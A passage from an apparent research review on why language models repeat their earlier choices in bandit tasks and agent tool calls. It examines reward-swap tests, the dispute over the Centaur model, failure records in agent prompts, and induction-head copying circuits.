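L(a) marks the last choice, as in the one-step stickiness model, and c is a fixed scaling constant. Half of the players have s = +1 and favour their last choice, and the rest have s = −1 and avoid it. On 90% of trials the player takes the arm with the highest score, and on the other 10% it picks one of the four arms at random. The weight w sets how much rewards count, from w = 0, where they have no influence, to w = 1, where the last choice has none.

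For each of seven weights, Xie trained predictors on 1,000 players and tested them on the last 50 choices of 250 new players. The predictors were a GRU (a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time), a small transformer, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Xie trained each one once on choices and rewards and once on choices alone.

At w = 1, Llama's error was 0.392 with rewards and 0.475 without them, against 1.386 for guessing. Choices alone therefore gave 92% of the improvement over guessing, even though the players had no reason other than reward to prefer any arm. This is possible because past choices carry information about past rewards. A player who has taken arm 3 on eight of the last ten trials has presumably found it rewarding, and a predictor can infer this without seeing the payoffs. A person's choices also reflect stable habits. *Cross-Centaur* found that people's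 choices in one task help predict their behavior in a different task.

Simple repetition accounts for much of the accuracy. In the training data at w = 1, predicting from the last choice alone gives an error of about 0.665, which corresponds to a player who repeats 82% of its choices, even though these players have no built-in tendency to repeat. Some of the networks' advantage over this baseline probably comes from the random picks. A player who has settled on arm 3 and picks arm 1 at random will usually return to arm 3 on the next choice, whereas the baseline predicts arm 1 again.

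Xie compared the choice-only networks with four simple models fitted to the training players: the repeat-last-choice baseline, the overall frequency of each arm, a table of how often each arm follows every other arm, and a model that repeats the choice from a fixed number of trials ago. The networks beat all four at every weight. But none of the four has a gradual choice trace, which would also predict the returns after random picks, so it's unclear how much the networks learned beyond such a trace.

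The baselines were also at a disadvantage because each was fitted to all players at once. At w = 0, players who favour their last choice repeat it 92.5% of the time, and players who avoid it repeat it 2.5% of the time. A single repeat probability for both groups has an error of 1.27, hardly better than guessing. With a separate probability for each player, the average error would be about 0.77. When the players are language models, each combination of model and prompt should get its own p.

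### Swapping one player's rewards for another's

Researchers can also test for reward learning by training a predictor with rewards and then altering the rewards. If the predictor's accuracy barely drops, they may conclude that the players hardly used rewards. Xie tested this inference by replacing each player's rewards, trial by trial, with another player's, while leaving all the choices unchanged. For comparison, Xie applied the rule that had generated the choices, with its true parameters, to the same altered logs.

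| Predictor at w = 1 | Error with real rewards | Error with swapped rewards | Mismatch with the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.356 | 2.423 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.392 | 0.586 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.870 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.592 |

The swap raised the true rule's error by 2.067 nats but Llama's by only 0.194. Rewards determined all of these players' choices except the random picks, so a predictor's weak response to rewards doesn't show that the player ignored them. Llama's response was probably weak because past choices and past rewards mostly point to the same arm in the training logs. A network can therefore rely heavily on the choices, which the swap leaves intact.

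The last column compares the responses more directly. For each trial, Xie calculated how much the swap changed the probability of each arm under the predictor and under the true rule. The mismatch is half the sum of the absolute differences between these changes. A Rescorla–Wagner model with a softmax had an error of 0.556 on the real logs, worse than any of the networks, but its mismatch was only 0.407 because it uses only rewards to make predictions, so its predictions change when the rewards change.

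The trade-off did not appear in Xie's second task, a grid of 25 squares in which neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. With full reward weight, Llama predicted better than the Rescorla–Wagner model (1.946 against 2.182) and had a smaller mismatch (0.368 against 0.487). Llama's error still rose by less than half as much as the true rule's (0.715 against 1.504).

The size of the rise in error is a poor measure of reward dependence, even for the true rule. After a swap, the rule often favours the wrong arm and gives the player's actual choice a probability of 0.025, a loss of 3.69 nats each time. Replacing every reward with 50, the value at which all arms start, leaves the arms tied, so the rule predicts at chance. In a separate set of simulated players, this raised the rule's error by only 1.043, about half as much as a swap did.

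Tampering with the input can also make choices appear to depend on rewards when they don't. Deleting the rewards from the transformer's input raised its error by 0.257 at w = 0, where rewards had no influence on the choices. The transformer probably did worse because it had not been trained on logs without rewards.

Training one predictor with rewards and another without them avoids this problem. In the grid task, the difference between Llama's two errors was 0.001 at w = 0 and grew with every increase in w, reaching 0.240 at w = 1. So a clear difference on new players is decent evidence that rewards mattered. But the size of the difference is a poor measure of how much they mattered, because 0.240 is only a fifth of Llama's improvement over guessing in a task where reward learning drove every choice except the random ones.

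Xie trained Llama only once per condition, and the simulated players are much simpler than people. The experiment can still show that an inference fails, because that takes only one clear counterexample, but it can't show how strongly any real person relied on rewards.

### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It often predicts new participants' choices better than cognitive models written for the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argued that much of this advantage comes from sequential dependencies in people's choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the prompt contained no psychological task, and on other tasks it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the choice history.

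Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, reduced the prompt to the choices alone. Centaur still did significantly better than the cognitive models on two of four tasks, though it did best on all four with the full prompt. They also replaced the instructions with a command to always answer J, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. That seems too strong, since Centaur was trained to predict what a person pressed, and the rest of the prompt showed people pressing other keys.

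Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with eight smaller models that they had fine-tuned on the same data. They removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments in steps and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − error after removal) / (ln k − error with the full prompt)

R is 1 if the removal does not reduce the model's accuracy and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. It averaged 0.84 without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the content of stimuli and outcomes with phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. It was −0.26 when the model had only the choices and a list of valid keys. Removing the content of stimuli and outcomes accounted for 75.7% of the total drop. They conclude that choice history alone does not explain the models' accuracy.

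That average hides very different results for individual tasks, including several bandits. Oh and Gobet also report errors for Centaur itself:

| Task | Full prompt | Choices only | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Iowa gambling task (four card decks) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Structured bandit (eight arms) | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.08 |
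| Two-armed bandit | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Probabilistic instrumental learning | 0.50 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Two-step task (2016 version) | 0.48 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

On the first three tasks, Centaur predicted people's choices better from their past choices alone than the cognitive model did from the full record. On the last two, it did far worse than guessing. Applying the formula to Centaur's errors on all 27 tasks gives an average R of about −0.24, but a median of +0.24. Five tasks pull the average below zero: the instrumental learning task, three two-step tasks and a bandit with changing payoffs. Without them, the average is about 0.4.

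Part of the collapse on these tasks may come from the test itself. In a two-step task, for example, the available options depend on the stage. A bare list of choices doesn't show which options are available, but the guessing score is calculated as if the guesser knows. More generally, an error above the guessing level means that a model made confident wrong predictions from an unfamiliar prompt, not that the choices contained no useful information. To measure that information, Oh and Gobet would have had to train models on choices alone, as Xie did.

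Centaur uses stimuli and outcomes, and its accuracy drops without them, but on several bandit tasks people's past choices alone are enough for most of its advantage over guessing. Neither finding shows how much the people themselves relied on rewards.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the criticism shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the broader programme, because the criticism covers only four tasks and Centaur still does best with the full prompt.

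### Predicting a person's repetition and repeating one's own choices

Centaur uses choice history in these tests to predict a person's choices, so its reliance on that history is not perseveration. If the person repeats their previous choice 90% of the time, a good predictor should give that choice a probability of about 0.9. In the bandit experiments described earlier, the prompt contained the language model's own choices, and its task was to earn rewards. Repeating a choice in that setting is the model's own behaviour and can reduce its rewards.

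When researchers let a predictor play, they draw a choice from its predicted probabilities, add the choice and its outcome to the log, and ask for the next prediction. A person's long streak of choosing X is evidence that X has been rewarding. A streak that the predictor began by chance isn't, but it looks the same in the log. A predictor that relies on past choices will therefore tend to prolong its own streaks, whatever the rewards. This could explain why Centaur moved away from the old option only weakly in the 32 runs with a reversal described earlier. Scores for predicting people can't reveal the problem, because the log always contains the person's real choices, including every switch that the predictor failed to predict.

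## Changing the history in the prompt to find what causes repetition

In an ordinary bandit run, choices and payoffs enter the prompt together, so researchers have to separate their effects afterwards through statistical fitting. They can avoid much of that work by writing the history themselves, listing choices the language model never made, in any number and order and with any outcomes. They can also have the model respond to thousands of versions of the same history, with no answer affecting the next. The nearest equivalent for people is the forced-choice trial, which Schubert and colleagues also used with Claude.

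### Crossing action counts with payoffs

A minimal design needs 12 lines of history about planets X and Y, six of them wins. One planet appears eight times and the other four. The versions share the same sequence of wins and losses and differ only in which planet each line names. The frequent planet can have a higher win rate than the rare one (5 wins in 8 visits against 1 in 4), the same win rate (4 in 8 against 2 in 4) or a lower one (3 in 8 against 3 in 4). The last line names either the frequent planet or the rare one, which makes six conditions in total.

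The table shows how often three simple players would choose the frequent planet. The value learner chooses based on each planet's average payoff, with an inverse temperature of 5. The frequency copier chooses each planet in proportion to how often it appears, and the last-line copier repeats the final choice nine times out of ten.

| Frequent planet is | Last line names | Value learner | Frequency copier | Last-line copier |
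|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Frequent planet | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Better | Rare planet | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Equal | Frequent planet | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Equal | Rare planet | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Worse | Frequent planet | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Worse | Rare planet | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

A real model may do some of each, and a regression can estimate how much:

log-odds of choosing the frequent planet = g + β · D + k · L

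D is the frequent planet's average payoff minus the rare one's, and L is +1 if the last line names the frequent planet and −1 if it names the rare one. The value learner has β = 5 and its other parameters set to zero, the frequency copier has g = 0.69, and the last-line copier has k = 2.20.

Half of the outcome columns should end in a win and half in a loss. A learner with a high learning rate also responds to the last line, but a win and a loss push its choice in opposite directions, so the effects largely cancel. Each letter should be the frequent one equally often and come first in the question equally often. The names should be neutral, because Austin and colleagues found that informative labels reduce exploration.

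Asymmetric learning can still look like copying here. When the planets pay equally, a player with learning rates of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones comes to value the planet it visits more often slightly more. With values starting at 0.5 and β = 5, it chooses that planet about 58% of the time. Withholding some outcomes prevents this. If both planets have four visits with the same results, and the frequent one has four more whose results "were not recorded", the extra visits produce no prediction errors. The learned values then stay equal whatever the learning rates, so any remaining preference for the frequent planet has to come from something else.

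### Frequency bias in constructed histories

Schmied and colleagues built histories of this general kind for a task with ten coloured buttons. They started each history with 2 to 10 steps of random button presses, then repeated the last action up to 100 more times. For each history, they measured the probability that a Gemma2 model gave to every button.

They sorted the answers into three groups: "frequent" for the most common action in the history, "greedy" for the action with the best reward so far, and "other" for the rest. If an action was both frequent and greedy, they counted it as greedy. So whenever the model gave a "frequent" answer, the prompt showed another action with a better reward, which makes a high share of such answers hard to explain by learned value.

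The 2-billion-parameter model became more certain of the repeated action the more often it appeared in the history, and its share of frequent answers reached 96%. The 27-billion-parameter model became less certain as the repetitions increased, and its share was 14%. It still explored too little, but this was because it mostly chose the greedy action.

The design doesn't separate frequency from recency, because the repeated action is also always the last one. A model that copied only the last line would choose the same action. The 2-billion-parameter model's growing certainty suggests that the number of copies matters, but each added copy also lengthens the unbroken run at the end of the prompt. Scattering the copies through the history would show whether their number or the length of the run is responsible.

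Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the payoffs it earned after reasoning in its own words. For histories with up to 10 repetitions, the share of frequent answers fell from 70% to 35%, while "other" answers, which were neither frequent nor the best so far, rose from 8% to 35%. The greedy share must therefore have risen only from 22% to 30%, so the change looks more like added exploration than better use of the payoffs. With many repetitions, the frequent share stayed high.

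They suggest that frequency bias comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate text. That is plausible, but the fine-tuning result is weak evidence for it, since training on rewards can reduce a bias regardless of where it came from.

### The text of a failed call and the message about it

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated the effect of an action's text from the effect of its outcome in agents, which are language models that act by writing calls to software tools. When a call fails, the program running the model usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue. Gumaan tested whether this record makes the model less likely to write the same call again.

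The main experiment used a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and writing files. It covered six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan made each failing call by altering a correct one, for example by dropping an argument, so that every model faced the same mistakes. The "corrective gain" compares the log-probability of the failing call before and after the record:

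G = log P(call | history) − log P(call | history + call + error message)

A positive G means that the record discourages repetition. To split it up, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure:

text effect = log P(call | history + call + neutral message) − log P(call | history)

message effect = log P(call | history + call + error message) − log P(call | history + call + neutral message)

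Adding the two effects cancels the neutral terms and leaves −G. The neutral message serves the same purpose as the unrecorded outcomes in the planet design.

| Model | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Text effect (nats) | Message effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
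| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 11.7 | 2.2 |

The repeat probabilities are normalised over four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The mean gain was −17.4 nats per call, or about −1 nat per token, and the text effect accounted for 83% of it. The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentions the tool and the argument again.

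With greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the record and in none before it. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, whose rates were 43%, 41% and 27%. The other three models had rates of 3% or below. A rise in log-probability was therefore much more widespread than an actual repeat.

Gumaan found the same pattern in a second task, in which three of the models repaired short Python programs and saw the interpreter's real error output. The error output slightly discouraged repetition, but the text effect was far larger.

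Gumaan also compared the error message with a false report that the same call had succeeded. The difference averaged only 0.8 nats, with repetition slightly more likely after the error message. This resembles a player who stays equally often after wins and losses, but the result is harder to interpret than it would be in a bandit task. An agent should move on to the next step after a successful call, so both messages are reasons not to repeat the call.

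### Count, recency and wording

Further tests on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B changed how the prompt recorded the failure. Each figure is the change from the usual record in the log-probability of the failed call.

| Change to the record | Change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Error message cut to a category name | −0.28 |
| Error message expanded with a hint about the correct argument | −0.20 |
| Instruction not to repeat a failed call | +0.07 |
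| Failed call moved before the earlier successful steps | −0.88 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| A different wrong call fails instead | −13.71 |
| Note on the failed attempt, without the call or a diagnosis | −18.62 |

The effects of the first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Recency has a small effect and repetition has a larger one, though the third copy adds much less than the second. Most of the effect comes from the first appearance of the call. The quotation result depends on the smaller model, which gained 1.31 nats. Qwen's figure was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

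Recording a different wrong call removes most, but not all, of the effect. The two wrong calls are alterations of the same correct call and share most of their words, so some copying remains possible. The correct call also shares many of these words, and its log-probability rose by 4.3 nats on average. But the failed call's rose by 13.1 nats more than that, so copying didn't raise every plausible call equally.

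### Remedies, and why deletion made repetition worse

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task and greedy decoding. "Repeats" is the share of failed calls that exactly matched an earlier failed call in the same task. "Loops" is the share of tasks in which the agent used all its steps and repeated an action.

| What the agent sees or may write | Tasks solved | Repeats | Loops |
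|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call and error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, plus "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description of the failure in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Failed call and error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description, with exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting a failed step from the prompt seems like the obvious way to stop a model from copying it. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formal argument for starting again with a clean prompt. In its mathematical model, a chain of T tool calls succeeds with probability (1 − ε₀)^T from a clean prompt and (1 − ε₁)^T after a failed attempt, where ε₀ and ε₁ are the error rates per call and ε₁ is higher. For ten calls with error rates of 2% and 14%, the probabilities of success are 82% and 22%.

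The argument assumes each attempt is a new random draw, which is not true of greedy decoding. Deleting the failed step restores the exact prompt that led to the mistake, so the model makes the same mistake again. If an agent's second call fails and it repeats that call on the four remaining steps, four of its five failures are repeats, which matches the observed 80%. Sampling at a higher temperature could produce a different call from the restored prompt.

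This is repetition without perseveration, because the model cannot repeat a past choice for its own sake if the prompt doesn't show that choice. The same repetition would occur in a bandit task at temperature 0 if the experimenter deleted every loss from the history.

The comparison also weakens the claim that failure records backfire. The agent repeated 31% of its failed calls when the prompt included the call and its error message, compared with 80% when there was no record. The earlier experiment suggested the opposite because it used failing calls that the models would not have written themselves, so their probability was already low and could not fall much further. An agent's own mistake under greedy decoding starts as its most probable call, so a record of it has little scope to make it more likely. Copying still seems to have done some harm, since replacing the call with a description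 roughly halved the repeats, but with 24 tasks that difference could be chance.

Asking the model not to repeat a failed call had no measurable effect on the call's log-probability. Gumaan attributes this to language models' poor handling of negative instructions that have to overcome a string still in the prompt. In the free-running tasks, the estimated change in repeats was −17 percentage points on matched tasks, with an interval from −44 to +12, which neither establishes a benefit nor excludes a large one. The agent solved four more tasks with the instruction, but the experiment can't show why. The paper later reports that the instruction increased repetition and that the description increased success, but its own results show the reverse.

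To block exact repeats, the decoder, the program that picks each token, forbids the token that would complete a call that has already failed. This cut repeats to 8% without changing the number of tasks solved. In one case the agent kept retrying its failed call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument, so each attempt counted as a new call. The 8% may therefore understate how often the agent was stuck.

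Removing repetition didn't make this agent more successful, partly because 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the task required a call. The free-running results come from one very small model. Within the SmolLM2 family, the harm from the failure record shrank from 23.9 to 13.9 nats as the models grew. A line through all six models reaches zero at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

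### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated Gumaan's decomposition on larger models, but several related experiments have planted mistakes in their prompts. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice science questions with wrong answers planted in earlier turns. When the models erred, they often picked the planted answer, and they became more susceptible as the number of planted mistakes grew. The mistakes were drawn at random from the options, so the models' own preferences can't explain the match.

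*Contextual Drag* (2026) found a similar effect in reasoning models, strongest in smaller open-weight models and weaker in frontier models. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions stayed similar in structure to the failed draft in the prompt. Labelling the draft as incorrect didn't remove the effect, which agrees with Gumaan's finding that the text of an action matters more than the message about it.

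*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's own history on a long task. More planted errors led to more new errors, even in large models. This effect is less specific than perseveration, because a model can make more errors without repeating any particular one.

Repeating a failed action is sometimes correct. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), tools failed at random 15% of the time, so a good agent should try the same call again. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually did so after about 59% of failures, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B never retried immediately. Preventing agents from repeating failed calls would therefore be harmful in this setting. The GPT-OSS 20B result also shows that small models don't always repeat their last action.

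### Removing past candidates from the prompt

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on designing experiments in chemistry and biology. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 seven search problems, such as finding the best ligand, base and solvent for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of candidates and then received their measured results. The prompt listed every earlier candidate.

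The models rarely strayed far from that list. Reasoning models proposed candidates that differed from earlier ones in fewer components than those of almost any statistical search method. The one exception was a method that deliberately changes a single component of the best candidate. Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness". The term is broader than perseveration because it also covers new candidates that share most of their components with earlier ones.

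To test what causes the repetition, the researchers used agents that had a statistical tool for predicting how good each candidate is and how uncertain that prediction is. They removed the list of past candidates from the prompt, while the tool kept all the data. They also switched off the tool's filters, which a model could use to keep imposing the same preferences. A further test with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 varied the list and the filters separately.

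Removing the list made proposals more novel with or without the filters, while removing only the filters had little effect. But the agents closed only about a sixth of the gap in novelty between their proposals and random ones. Random choice isn't a sensible target, and the agents reached the range of Thompson sampling on another measure, the preference for uncertain candidates. Even so, Akke and colleagues go too far in concluding that removing the history "removes the failure mode".

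The effect on performance was mixed. On a scale where random search scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, removing both the list and the filters changed the score by between −0.06 and +0.02 when the prompt gave the real chemical names, and by between −0.02 and +0.05 when it disguised the problem as an abstract one. Removing the list seemed to help more on problems that reward wide exploration, but seven problems are too few to establish that.

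Removing the list takes away both past actions and past outcomes, so the test can't show which of them kept the models near earlier candidates. A model that copies the list would stay near those candidates whatever their results, but so would a model that overreacts to the first good result. Akke and colleagues found signs of overreaction, since the models' stated beliefs moved more after new data than a rational agent's would. They also describe an earlier study in which shuffling the outcomes hardly changed the performance of open-source models, which fits copying better. Shuffling the outcomes and removing the list in the same experiment would test both explanations on the same models.

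### Temperature

Temperature changes how often a model departs from its preferred choice, but not necessarily why it prefers that choice. The results of Wang and colleagues' equal-payoff bandit fit this description well. After a warm-up period, the models repeated their choice after 96% to 99% of losses at all but the highest temperature setting. Doubling the temperature should halve the log-odds of staying, which predicts a rate of 83% to 91%. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek stayed after 85% of losses.

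The calculation is rough, because it starts from averages and each extra switch changes the later history. But it gives no reason to think that a higher temperature made DeepSeek learn differently. In the unequal bandit at that temperature, Gemini-2.5 changed planet after 51% of losses and also after 32% of wins, so much of the added switching was away from choices that had just won.

*DORA Explorer* (2026) found a similar trade-off. At temperatures up to 1, the model settled early on a poor arm, and in up to 95% of runs it stopped choosing the best arm altogether. Higher temperatures reduced this problem but produced more invalid answers and kept the model from staying with a good arm. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0 during a run worked better than any fixed value, though the model still didn't reliably choose the best arm.

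### Reasoning before answering

The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern of perseveration in the four-armed bandit, even when the models thought longer. In the ten-button task of Schmied and colleagues, models without reasoning tried about 25% of the buttons. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones tried 65%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports an even clearer benefit. With thinking enabled, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong.

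Reasoning did not help in the biochemical searches. It moved proposals closer to past candidates, although 92% of the reasoning texts mentioned exploration. This may be because reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer from the current question alone. In a large search space, the model may instead start its reasoning from the listed candidates. Adding an instruction to consider the whole search space also had no detectable effect on novelty.

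These experiments mostly compare final choices, so they don't show whether reasoning weakens the tendency to copy or overrides it. The planet design could help distinguish the two if researchers ran all of its cells with reasoning on and off. A fall in g would mean less preference for the frequent planet, while a rise in β alone would mean the model followed payoffs more strictly but kept its old preference.

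### Summaries in place of the full history

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of presenting an agent's past in eight tasks, including mazes, web shopping and crafting. The first kept every round, and the second kept only the last six. The third let the history grow to twelve rounds, then cut it back to the latest round. The fourth made the same cuts but added a written summary of what had happened. They used a temperature of 0.8 because greedy decoding can trap an agent in a loop. The table gives average scores.

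| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic cuts | Periodic cuts and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

On average, all three models did worst with the full history, and adding a summary after cutting it gave no further benefit. Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries help mainly because they remove the verbatim record. The averages support this, but they measure success, not repetition, and cutting the history also shortens the prompt. Some tasks needed the older information. In a simulated household, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with the full history and 54.5 with periodic cuts.

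They also generated two actions for the same situation, one from the full history and one from a recent part of it, then trained the model to prefer the second. This training used no rewards from the tasks. It raised Qwen3-8B's average with the full history from 54.4 to 59.0, but didn't improve Llama's.

In a bandit task, a summary can remove the repeated text while keeping the relevant payoffs. Schmied and colleagues gave their models a count and an average reward for each button, but they placed this summary after the full history, so the models could still copy the repeated actions. A cleaner test would replace the twelve lines of the planet design with two, such as "X: 8 visits, 4 wins" and "Y: 4 visits, 2 wins", so that each planet's name appears equally often. If g falls to zero, the preference for the frequent planet probably came from the repeated text. If g stays the same, the model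 may prefer the option it has more information about, which is a response to uncertainty and would need a separate term in the fit.

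## Whether copying circuits such as induction heads produce the repetition

Rewriting the prompt can show that a model repeats a choice because its history contains the text of that choice, but it can't show which part of the network is responsible. The leading candidate is the induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came next. Researchers have studied induction heads closely in ordinary text, but nobody appears to have switched them off while a language model played a bandit task or worked as an agent. That they cause repeated choices is therefore still a hypothesis, though it makes fairly precise predictions.

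### An induction head on a bandit log

The transformers behind language models process text as a sequence of tokens. At each position, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Each head gives the earlier positions weights that add up to 1, and positions with more weight contribute more.

Suppose a prompt contains these lines and stops after the last one:

Trial 1: choice=X reward=0

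Trial 2: choice=X reward=1

Trial 3: choice=Y reward=0

Trial 4: choice=

Treating "choice=" as a single token, the circuit described by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, works as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The letters X, X and Y in the first three lines now carry the information that they came after "choice=".
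2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "choice=", with that information. It finds three matches and puts most of its attention on the three letters.
3. The head raises the score of each letter in proportion to the attention on it.

The circuit needs two layers because the earlier letter and the final "choice=" initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. A real tokeniser might make "=" a separate token, and "=" also comes before every reward. A head that matched only "=" would then promote digits as well as letters, but some induction heads match several preceding tokens.

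The effect on the choice is

log-odds of X = κ · (attention on X − attention on Y)

where κ is the head's copying strength. If the three matches receive equal attention, X gets two thirds and Y one third. With κ = 3, the log-odds are 1 and the probability of choosing X is 0.73. If attention instead halves with each trial further back, the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Y then has the larger share, and the probability of X falls to 0.39.

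When attention shrinks by a constant factor with each trial further back, the attention on X in a long log equals the choice trace C(X), and κ is the stickiness parameter. A head with no preference for recent matches produces a frequency bias, while one that attends only to the latest match copies the last line.

Copying of this kind should not depend on payoffs, because information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "choice=X reward=0", the X comes before the reward, so whatever a head copies from that X can't reflect what the choice earned. Information about the reward has to come from other attention, directed at later tokens. Printing the outcome before the choice would remove this constraint, so word order is worth varying in an experiment.

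Copying should also depend on the exact wording. If the history says "picked X" and the prompt ends with "choice=", the two don't match literally. If every line uses a new name for the same option, with a key at the top, there is no repeated label to copy. These predictions hold less strictly in large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied random sequences but also matched words with their translations, so a synonym might weaken copying without stopping it.

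### Repetition that reinforces itself

Each time a model copies one of its earlier choices, it adds another copy to the prompt. If it attends equally to all earlier choices, the formula above has a tipping point at κ = 2. Below this value, the effect of an early run of Xs fades and the choices drift back towards an even split. Above it, the model settles on one option even without learning from rewards, and chooses it about 93% of the time at κ = 3 and 98% at κ = 4.

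That resembles the equal-payoff bandit, but pure copying can't explain all of those results. At a decoding temperature of 0, a model that started with X and only copied would choose X forever, but Gemini-2.5 often left X early and stayed on Y.

The first evidence about these mechanisms came from ordinary text, when Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and over the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Switching off induction heads in small models removed much of this ability, but the researchers did not run this experiment on their full-sized models.

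As the models gained the new ability, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The equivalent mistake in a bandit task would be to choose X again because X had come next earlier in the sequence, even though X had just lost.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences up to 100 times in the input of a model with 750 million parameters and recorded the probability of each next token. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. Sentences that were more probable to begin with gained more, so copying could amplify a slight initial preference for one label.

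In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in models with up to 65 billion parameters. In LLaMA-7B, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of A after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. They then kept only two tokens the same in each repetition and replaced the rest with random ones. The probability of the second token rose from 0 to about 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, however large the gap. Many bandit prompts use the adjacent arrangement, with "Planet" or "Machine" directly before the letter.

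The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that inserting the word "purple" more often into a conversation made speech models say it more often over the next 20 seconds.

Yan and colleagues found stronger reinforcement in larger models, whereas Schmied and colleagues found a weaker frequency bias in a larger model. These results are compatible because the repeated sentences in Yan and colleagues' study contained no payoffs that could offset copying. A larger model might copy just as readily but give payoffs more weight, so its weaker frequency bias is poor evidence that its copying circuits are weaker.

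### Switching off components during repetitive text

None of these measurements identifies the component that causes the repetition. Researchers look for it with ablation, which means removing a component's output while the model runs and seeing what changes. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) ablated components in Llama-3.1-8B at the point where each of 100 generated texts began to loop.

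Ablating the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores sharply reduced repetition. But ablating random heads also reduced it somewhat, and ablating a larger share of induction heads reduced it less than ablating 3% did. Ablating the top 3% also impaired the model on a separate task, in which it used ten labelled examples to decide whether a sequence followed a pattern. The share of patterned sequences it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points.

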